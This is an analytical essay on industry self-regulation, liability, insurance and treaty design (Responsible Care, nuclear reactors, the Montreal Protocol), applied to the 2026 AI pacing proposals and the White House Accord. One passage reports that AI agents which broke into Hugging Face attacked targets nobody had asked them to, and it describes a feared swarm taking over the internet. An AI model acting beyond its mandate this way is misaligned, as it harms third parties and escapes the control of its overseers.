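In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies also shared a damaged reputation, and their trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the programme to 1989. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accidents and dealings with the public. At first, no outside inspector checked whether members complied, and the association did not expel those that fell short.

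King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. They concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. A company could benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the expensive work to others, and heavy polluters had the most to gain from doing so. Some of the difference could therefore come from which companies joined rather than from the programme itself.

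In two studies, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later compared plants whose owners had joined with similar plants whose owners had not. Members' plants released more toxic pollution but had fewer accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbors who may never notice. A voluntary code may work better where companies already have a private reason to follow it.

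By 2002 the industry had added some of what was missing, including a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programmes tend to have impartial checks and an outside threat from regulators or campaign groups. INPO had something like both from early on. It also had far fewer companies to watch, with 26 utilities running all of America's reactors by 2011.

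### When reactor owners had to compete

Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. Under regulation, a utility's return had depended little on how well its reactor ran. The new owners earned the market price for whatever electricity they produced. Some policymakers feared that these owners would neglect safety to save money.

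In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared changes in safety at reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at reactors that were not, so that industry-wide improvements would not count as effects of the sales. By several measures, safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity. In a summary for a general audience, Hausman wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved.

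Her explanation is that managers in a competitive market lose money when a safety incident stops the plant. At an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $720,000 a day while running and nothing while shut, so careful maintenance can pay for itself.

This is good evidence against the view that competition always punishes caution. But meltdowns are too rare for such a study to measure, and a precaution against a very rare accident may bring in no extra revenue. The new owners still answered to INPO and the NRC, so Hausman did not test competition without rules. The institutions that regulated utilities had built together did, however, survive the arrival of competition.

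An AI developer that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to a rival, whereas a power company gains nothing from being the first to produce a megawatt-hour. If an unreliable model would lose those customers anyway, the developer is in a position closer to that of the reactor owners Hausman studied.

### Why liability fails when the harm is too large

Liability deters a company less when the harm it could cause exceeds what it owns, because a bankrupt company pays only part of the damages. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

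Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and its model could cause $100 billion of damage. A $50 million safeguard would lower the chance of this by one in a thousand, which saves the public $100 million on average, twice what the safeguard costs. But the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected liability by only $10 million, and it does better without the safeguard. Doubling the damages to $200 billion would not change the developer's incentive.

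Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer checks the safeguards and prices the risk accordingly. If the developer has to carry $20 billion of cover on top of its own assets, the safeguard saves it $20 million in premiums as well as the original $10 million. The total of $30 million is still less than $50 million. Trout put the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company at about $20 billion in 2025, so they could not close the gap in this example.

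### Trout's use of the nuclear precedent

In 2024 Trout proposed adapting the nuclear system to what he called Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, whether or not it had been careless, and would have to carry insurance. One of his reasons was that the developer that moves fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger. An insurance premium makes even an overconfident developer pay now for the risk of a distant loss.

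A year later, Trout was working for a company that insures AI and had changed his mind about the main problem. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion, but he judged that many of the startups probably could not. He based this on finances from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026, so a $20 billion claim would be less likely to ruin it today. For the largest developers, the problem is now mainly harms of hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

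Trout came to think that the race for market share and the industry's shared reputation mattered more than bankruptcy. He guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

His 2025 proposal therefore resembles NEIL and INPO more than Price-Anderson. A few leading developers would have to insure their catastrophic risks, ideally through one mutual they jointly owned. The mutual could inspect them, pay for safety research and share what it learned, without any developer fearing that its contribution was helping a rival for free. A company could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Outside auditors, which some AI laws and the White House Accord already call for, could do some of the inspections.

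Trout contrasts this with requiring many companies to carry perhaps $100 million of cover for all kinds of accidents. Insurers would compete for that business and might underprice it, while the largest developers insured themselves.

Trout's own analysis contains an objection to the mutual. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, and courts often judge carelessness by comparing the company with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry can therefore keep claims down by keeping the common standard low. Trout's remedy is strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless. A mutual owned by the leading developers would also need a regulator to watch for capture, as INPO has the NRC.

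It is less clear that AI developers are hostages of each other. The utilities of 1979 shared the damage from an accident and could not win the careless owner's customers. An AI developer might suffer from a regulatory backlash after a rival's accident but also win some of the rival's customers. If it expects to gain more than it loses, it has little reason to help prevent the accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) discusses changing this by making the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible company can't. In the example with $100 billion of damage, the other developers would owe up to $70 billion, so the $50 million safeguard would be worth $70 million to them. But the nuclear industry had a similar arrangement before 1979, and it did not lead the owners to police each other.

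### Damages for near misses

Since a court can't collect enough after a catastrophe, the law professor Gabriel Weil would have it collect more after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes this as expanding punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to cover the expected loss that such an accident revealed.

Suppose that for every catastrophe costing $1 trillion there are 100 near misses of the same kind. If a court adds $10 billion to the damages for each near miss, developers pay $1 trillion in total. A large company can survive a $10 billion judgment, so it has to take the threat seriously.

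Punitive damages for near misses can work only if near misses come before the catastrophe and someone notices them and sues. The court also has to estimate the chance that each one would have become a catastrophe, and an estimate of one in 1,000 instead of one in 100 would cut the extra damages from $10 billion to $1 billion. Developers would have a new reason to hide incidents, whereas INPO's confidentiality was meant to encourage frankness. Large and unpredictable awards are also hard to insure, so other scholars want to limit or bar punitive damages.

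### What insurers actually offer

By 2025 some insurers were adding AI exclusions to their ordinary business policies. Others had policies that neither included nor excluded AI, and so might cover losses that nobody had priced. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) maps these silent exposures alongside the exclusions and the newer policies written specifically for AI. Its tests for whether a risk is insurable include whether losses happen by chance and whether anyone can estimate their likelihood and size. Those estimates are hard to make for a catastrophe caused by a new kind of model, because there are no past cases to learn from.

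Startups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, sell insurance for AI, as do established insurers such as Chubb and Munich Re. Trout found in 2025 that these policies covered only small and medium accidents involving the product itself. They may help a careful developer prove its quality to business customers, but they do much less for people outside the market.

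Trout expects insurers either to refuse to cover catastrophes or to charge more than 10 percent of the policy limit each year, compared with 0.05 to 0.5 percent for typical insurance against cyberattacks. At 10 percent, $20 billion of cover would cost a developer $2 billion a year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests adding money from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their investment if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could raise far more than insurers can provide alone, but before pricing the risk, investors would also want someone to inspect the developers.

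## The ozone treaty: making it costly to stay outside

American reactor owners all answered to one regulator, which could shut their plants. Countries have no such regulator, and they can refuse to join a treaty they dislike. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave reluctant countries a reason to join, and every country eventually did.

### The problem in 1987

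The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and their chlorine destroys ozone. More ultraviolet light then reaches the ground and causes skin cancer and cataracts. The gas spreads around the whole planet no matter where it escapes, and some CFCs last for a century or more.

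A country that gave up CFCs paid for the substitutes itself and shared the benefit with everyone else. It might also achieve very little, because manufacturers could move to countries that hadn't signed the treaty. DuPont, the largest producer, warned of this problem, which economists call leakage. Poorer countries had a different objection. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people were responsible for over 90 percent of the CFCs (Sunstein, 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*).

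### The treaty, clause by clause

At the Montreal conference, the United States wanted a 95 percent cut and the European Community wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998. The treaty's more original parts concerned who would join.

The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven members, accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. A government could therefore ratify early without fearing that the limits would apply to it and hardly anyone else. The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989.

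Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. Restrictions on exports and on products containing CFCs came later. A non-member could keep trading if it showed that it was obeying the treaty's limits.

The treaty also capped each member's consumption, which it defined as production plus imports minus exports. A cap on production alone would have let members buy from non-members whatever they no longer made themselves. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A member that made 100 tons and exported 30 to a non-member was then counted as consuming 100 tons instead of 70, so the exports used up part of its own allowance.

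Developing countries that consumed little of the ozone-depleting chemicals got an extra ten years to comply, but they had to reach the same end point as rich countries. In 1990 the members added a fund through which rich countries pay poorer members' extra costs of complying. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 rich countries had paid in over $2.5 billion, according to economist Scott Barrett's pamphlet *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009).

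Members tightened the treaty regularly, adjusting or amending it seven times by 1998. They can speed up the cuts for a chemical the treaty already covers through an adjustment, which binds all of them. Adding a chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. A panel that includes industry experts advises on which substitutes are ready. This gave companies a reason to invent substitutes, because a good one could lead the members to phase out the chemical it replaced.

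### Barrett's tipping point

Barrett's central claim in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) is that a treaty has to restructure incentives so that countries do better by cooperating. He argues that the trade limits did this for ozone. Without them, countries faced a prisoner's dilemma, in which staying out is always better. The limits turned it into something closer to a stag hunt, in which joining is better once enough others have joined.

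The following example uses a later version of his model, whose equations appear in Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021). Suppose there are 21 identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 10 and benefits every country, itself included, by 2. If treaty members and non-members stop trading with each other, each country loses 1 for every trading partner on the other side.

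| Other countries that have joined | No trade ban: join | No trade ban: stay out | Trade ban: join | Trade ban: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | −8 | 0 | −28 | 0 |
| **5** | 2 | 10 | −13 | 5 |
| **10** | 12 | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| **14** | 20 | 28 | 14 | 14 |
| **15** | 22 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| **20** | 32 | 40 | 32 | 20 |

Without a trade ban, a country always does better by 8 if it stays out, so nobody joins and everyone gets 0. Now suppose there is a ban, and *z* other countries have joined. Joining still lowers a country's payoff by a net 8. The country also loses 1 for each of the 20 − *z* countries outside, because trade with them ends, but it keeps the 1 it gets from trade with each of the *z* countries inside. The advantage of joining is −8 − (20 − *z*) + *z*, or 2*z* − 28. The tipping point is therefore 14, and a country does better inside the treaty if more than 14 others have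 joined and better outside if fewer have.

The threshold for entry into force helps here. If the limits and the ban start only when 16 countries have ratified, early ratifiers lose nothing while they wait, and once the treaty starts, the other five countries gain by joining. A fund that paid each new member 4 would lower the tipping point from 14 to 12.

The ban must be severe enough, however. If a country lost only 0.3 for each trading partner it was cut off from, it would lose 6 under complete exclusion. That is less than the 8 it saves by staying out, so there would be no tipping point.

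Trade bans also hurt the countries that impose them, so outsiders may not believe a threat to impose one. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that the ozone treaty's threat was credible because members worried about leakage, which a ban would stop. He adds that members never had to carry out the threat.

Some evidence supports the idea of a tipping point. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite Wagner's finding that, because of the trade restriction, early ratifications led other countries to ratify. In their own laboratory experiment, groups voted on whether to tie trade to contributions to a public good. Groups that needed only one vote to create the tie tried it more often than groups that needed a majority large enough to pass the tipping point, but they were less likely to coordinate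 successfully and did worse overall.

### Would countries have acted anyway?

Sunstein gives more weight to national self-interest. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion. If the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still gain benefits worth $1,373 billion, about 65 times the unchanged cost. These figures depend on a forecast of more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165 and on a low discount rate. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would have gained by acting alone, so it wasn't in a prisoner's dilemma.

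DuPont's interests had changed as well. In 1986, after progress on substitutes for CFCs, it supported an international freeze. CFCs were not especially profitable, and American producers probably expected an advantage over foreign rivals in substitutes. European officials suspected that the Americans had already developed them in secret.

This explains why the United States pushed for a treaty better than it explains why other countries joined. The Europeans had wanted only a freeze, and Sunstein notes that countries with mostly dark-skinned populations had less to gain from preventing skin cancer. In the long run, the United States also needed other countries to take part. The EPA expected the ozone layer to shrink by 50 percent by 2100 without controls, by 49 percent if the United States acted alone, and by 1.2 percent under the treaty.

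Barrett calls the starting conditions unusually favourable. Cheap substitutes and the trade limits probably worked together, because the threat of losing trade can only outweigh a limited cost. In the example, if giving up CFCs cost 30 instead of 10, even a complete loss of trade would not persuade a country to join. The effects of the trade limits and the fund are harder to separate, because both gave the same poorer countries a reason to join at about the same time.

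### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, also had a threshold for entry into force, but countries that stayed outside faced no penalty. The United States never ratified it, partly out of concern about leakage. China and India joined because it didn't require them to cut emissions, and Russia received more emission rights than it needed. Kyoto's emission limits covered only five years, whereas the CFC cuts were permanent.

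Members of the Kyoto Protocol that broke its rules had little to fear. A country that emitted 100 tons too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tons in the next period. But the country had to consent to its next limit, so it could hold out for one high enough to cancel the penalty. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 percent above its target, and it withdrew from the treaty in 2011.

Kyoto might have failed even with better clauses. Magraw (2008) replied to Sunstein that a much broader set of activities causes climate change than causes ozone depletion. Trade limits are also harder to apply to carbon. A customs officer can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but making two identical steel bars may have caused very different emissions, depending on how the mills got their electricity. The ozone negotiators faced a smaller version of this problem when they intended to restrict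 products that were made with CFCs but no longer contained any. They dropped the idea after experts judged it impracticable.

### The CFC-11 breach

A large breach of the treaty in the 2010s occurred in a member country. All members were supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, which factories used to make the bubbles in insulating foam, by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators would still leak the gas, but its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily.

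In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in the concentration of CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. Scientists know roughly how fast CFC-11 breaks down, so they can estimate emissions from its concentration. Montzka's team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a source in the north, and other measurements pointed to eastern Asia.

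A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed the search with monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, using weather models to trace polluted air to its source. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, and most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Eastern China's increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody located the rest, partly because much of the world is out of range of such stations.

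Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had gathered evidence that 18 Chinese companies were using CFC-11 in foam. The Chinese government inspected factories and tightened enforcement. Between 2018 and 2019, annual global emissions of CFC-11 fell by about 18,000 tonnes, back to roughly their 2008–12 level.

China already belonged to the treaty, so the threat to outsiders did not apply. Public measurements exposed the breach, and the Chinese government, which wanted to stay in good standing, then acted against its own factories. The illegal emissions had gone on for about five years before scientists published the first evidence.

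They don't seem to have done lasting damage on a large scale. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the forecasts from the 2022 scientific assessment, the latest full one. If countries keep their current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

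### Chips in place of CFCs

Some people who want international limits on AI draw on this history. Aaron Scher names the Montreal Protocol as a precedent in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty. Josephine Schwab, in an online discussion among effective altruists, recommends that an AI agreement make leaving costly, for instance by placing conditions on market access.

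The closest parallel to Montreal's trade clause is in the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence. Under Article VI, members could sell AI chips and the machines for making them to other members but not to outsiders. Chips suit this purpose in some ways, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Members would also want to keep them from an outsider that was still racing, so the threat to withhold them would be credible for much the same reason as in 1987.

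But a trade limit gives a country a reason to join only if joining restores the trade. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China without any treaty. If China expected those restrictions to continue after it joined, access to chips would give it no reason to join. The draft treaty addresses this by presuming that chip sales within member countries will be approved. That creates a risk that a country will join, stock up and leave. Because chips last only a few years, the draft proposes stricter limits on the machines that make them than on the chips themselves.

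An outsider that can make its own chips also loses less by staying out, like the country in the example that loses only 0.3 per trading partner. A long embargo encourages outsiders to build their own chip industries. They may also retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg show that tying trade to a public good is more likely to leave a prisoner's dilemma in place when outsiders can retaliate. China showed that it can when it restricted exports of rare earth minerals in 2025.

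Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues against relying on chip controls alone. It recommends combining thresholds on computing power, limits on access to running models, and checks on who uses frontier systems through the cloud. An adversary would find it much harder to evade all of these at once. Countries would still need to coordinate the controls through an alliance, because acting separately leaves gaps between their rules.

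Market access is hard to use as leverage in AI. Members could refuse AI services from countries outside the treaty, but a customer can't tell from a model's answers how its developer trained it. A model trained without the required precautions is like a product made with CFCs that no longer contains any. The example has 21 equal countries, so a single holdout does little harm. But most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which have begun talks of their own. If either country stayed out, no number of smaller members could make up for its absence.

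Training also leaves no trace that drifts across borders as a gas does. The scientists who found the CFC-11 didn't need China's permission, because the wind carried the gas to Korea. A satellite can spot a large data centre, but it can't see what the chips inside are computing. Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It* therefore relies on methods that need the host country's cooperation, such as declarations of what the chips are doing, devices built into the chips, and rerunning declared work to check that it matches. If the inspecting agency still couldn't be sure, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

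Undetected cheating could be more serious with AI because AI may advance so quickly. The ozone layer could withstand five years of cheating, but in Gan's model the whole full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. DuPont could also sell other chemicals in place of CFCs, while no company has a comparable substitute for frontier AI. The threat of trade restrictions was enough to make countries change their refrigerants, but it may not be enough to make a country give up a lead in AI.

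## The 2026 proposals to slow AI together, and the White House Accord

The draft treaty on AI chips came from critics of the industry. In the summer of 2026, people inside the industry also began asking for a joint slowdown. Until then, each of their companies had made its own promises, which it could revise when a rival got close.

### A request from the employees

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). A day later, the count had reached 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic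 had endorsed the letter (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

The signatories asked for the means to slow down if it became necessary, but they didn't promise to do so. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they turned to the government because no single lab could risk slowing down alone. A single company also can't set up a system for checking its rivals.

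In 2023, Alaga and Schuett proposed a joint scheme in *Coordinated pausing*. Frontier models would be tested for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause the related work, and the other developers would be told and pause theirs too. A developer that looked for dangers and found one would therefore not fall behind its competitors.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly. AI systems had started to speed up the building of their successors, which he called recursive self-improvement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had also attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars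 in damage.

In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Now, he thought, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He did not want to halt training. Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

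- embedded evaluators, meaning outside teams such as METR's that work inside each company with an employee's access, check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models;
- coordination among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way;
- coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

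Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Amodei cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors work among a bank's own staff. But bank supervisors can draw on a regulator's powers, while METR can only report what it finds.

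The law firm Holland & Knight gives examples of how companies might coordinate. If a model could break into computer systems at a certain rate, its developer would have to obtain specified safety certifications before continuing. Companies could also limit the computing used for training, the kinds of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

Amodei described four agreements that governments could make, in order of increasing difficulty. They could ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons, agree to test models before release, set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, or slow AI development as a whole. He compared the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, which limited the possible destruction while letting each side keep a deterrent.

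### Who agreed, and what followed

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within two days, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Their endorsements differed. Sam Altman said OpenAI, too, would accept embedded evaluators. Elon Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

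Musk's version could make joint restraint harder to maintain because it slows only releases, which leaves more room for the hidden leads in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

| | Support | Opposition | Early results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Anthropic and OpenAI committed to them | Critics doubted the evaluators' independence | Both companies let evaluators in, with less than full access |
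| **Coordination among companies** | Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis backed pacing in general | President Trump; Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere | Six companies agreed to meet regularly about safety standards |
| **Agreement among states** | Amodei; the employees' letter | Trump, on a slowdown; Chinese state media | A US-China hotline for AI incidents |

In November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators. In December, Mowshowitz praised the companies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* for letting evaluators in, but wrote that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access of an employee because they had intellectual property to protect. That reason is understandable, but limited access may keep evaluators from seeing a company's newest methods, which are where a secret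 lead would come from.

The November essay was mainly about legislation. Amodei wanted a law with at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these voluntarily and hoped to formalize them. Mowshowitz supported independently audited risk assessments but could not see how to write the requirement so that it would be hard for a company to evade.

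### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors are illegal per se, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, and courts condemn them without examining their actual effects. Courts judge other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

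Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction of output, because competitors would be agreeing to limit the quantity, quality or pace of what they produce. If it did, a safety justification would be unlikely to make the agreement lawful. The halibut fleet's attempt to spread out its landings in the 1930s led to a Justice Department investigation on similar grounds.

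The Supreme Court has rejected public-spirited defences before. In 1978 it ruled against a society of engineers that defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, DC, who had refused new court appointments until the city raised their fees, although they argued that better pay would mean better representation for poor defendants. Even the rule of reason may not help the AI companies much, because it weighs benefits to competition, and a lower risk of catastrophe isn't obviously one.

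The form of an agreement therefore matters. Holland & Knight distinguishes between an agreement to slow capabilities and an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it leaves companies with the same reason to race.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint ventures in research, development and production. Courts must judge these ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government before any trouble arises owe a successful plaintiff only actual damages instead of triple damages. AI companies could probably use the act to develop safety tests together. However, it generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict a member's own research outside the venture, as a pacing agreement would. Holland & Knight calls the act's protection partial. The firm suggests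 that companies involve the government early and that Congress may need to create a new safe harbour, an exemption for conduct that meets set conditions. In a footnote, Amodei had suggested government mediation or an antitrust waiver.

A waiver would let companies make an agreement, but it would not make anyone join or comply. A law that limited speed directly would also bind unwilling companies, and it would remove the need for an agreement that a court could strike down. Amodei preferred this route. In a passage of his September essay that The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes, he called regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing. But he thought legislation might take too long and that companies should work on voluntary standards in the meantime.

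Altman welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He was right about much of what the companies had promised, because a company can let evaluators in or delay its own model without an agreement with a competitor. But a company that does either is still restraining itself unilaterally.

Verification also raises an antitrust problem. Companies can sustain restraint more easily when they know how far their rivals have got, but antitrust enforcers are suspicious of competitors who exchange sensitive plans. An evaluator might therefore have to report only whether a company had kept to a limit, without disclosing the details of its progress.

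### Four layers of control and no speed limit

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a lunch in Washington. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The signatories came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text, which has four layers:

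- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep the model from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and has problems fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

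The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They said they were committed to the four layers whether or not the law required them, and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". It has no penalty for a breach and no government agency to supervise compliance, according to The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. It names no auditors and, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, doesn't specify how they should test a model.

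None of the four layers limits how fast companies develop AI. A company could monitor its models, check its controls, hire an auditor, report to its board and still train its next model as fast as its chips allow. Companies would therefore have as much incentive to race as before, and in Gan's model they keep racing under the Accord.

The other conditions for stable caution are missing too. The auditors report to the company's own board, so a rival may never hear of a breach and be unable to respond. Participation is also incomplete. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD, Palantir executives and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the lunch but did not sign. No Chinese developer signed either. The newsletter AI Central argues that every signatory already had safety teams, outside evaluations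 and board oversight. If so, signing required little new from them.

MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) quotes Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, who objects that the companies can "define what counts as safety". Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). This worry has some precedent in Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference did much to keep early genetic engineering from advancing faster than knowledge of its risks, but they were not competing for customers.

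The Accord changed the Trump administration's stance on outside AI auditors. Officials had distrusted the groups best placed to evaluate AI models, partly because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slowing AI down. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland (2026) describes Trump's endorsement of outside auditors as a shift in the administration's position. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the Accord "a start". A later law requiring audits may now meet less resistance from the White House.

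### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce it?

Voluntary promises can have legal consequences once a company makes them in public. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish signatories that break their promises. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises independent audits but has none may be deceiving its customers.

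This gives the Accord more force than its critics allow, but the force is limited. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. It could fairly easily prove that a company had no outside auditor, but would have much more difficulty proving that the company's controls were not "robust", a word the Accord leaves undefined. For a first deception, the FTC can usually obtain only an order, and the company faces fines only if it breaks that order. Most importantly, the FTC could hold the companies only to what they promised, so a company that raced with all its auditors in place would not have deceived anyone.

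Courts could also use the Accord. The Cato Institute expects that audits would help them distinguish recklessness from a true accident, and that the four layers might in time become the standard of care for companies that never signed. But the companies that set the common standard would benefit from keeping it low, the same problem Trout saw in an industry-wide insurer.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has described the safety campaign as a strategy to shut out competitors through the cost of compliance, according to AI Central. Even so, on 30 September the agency disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies, which covers how they contained their agents and what they disclosed about incidents. The companies therefore have some reason to take the FTC seriously. The Cato Institute has the opposite worry, that vague promises leave the government free to punish whichever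 company it likes, and cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning.

### The charge that the leaders are protecting themselves

Ferguson is alleging regulatory capture, a charge that people with very different politics have also made. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing could end badly. But Karpf thought Anthropic was the wrong party to decide how fast everyone should go, because it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

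The American Conservative calls the plan a cartel. It argues that rich companies can afford evaluators and audits that a startup could not. The rules might also hold back open models, which anyone can download and run, and which may become the strongest competition for Anthropic and OpenAI. The magazine also doubts that the evaluators are independent. It claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. It also claims that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funds from a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

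AI Central sees the line about codifying the Accord's steps into law as the important one. If Congress did so, the six companies would have written the rules and complied with them before they took effect, while smaller developers would still have to build the same compliance systems. Gomez objected in particular to an antitrust waiver that could let a few commercially aligned companies write the rules for everybody.

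Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit.

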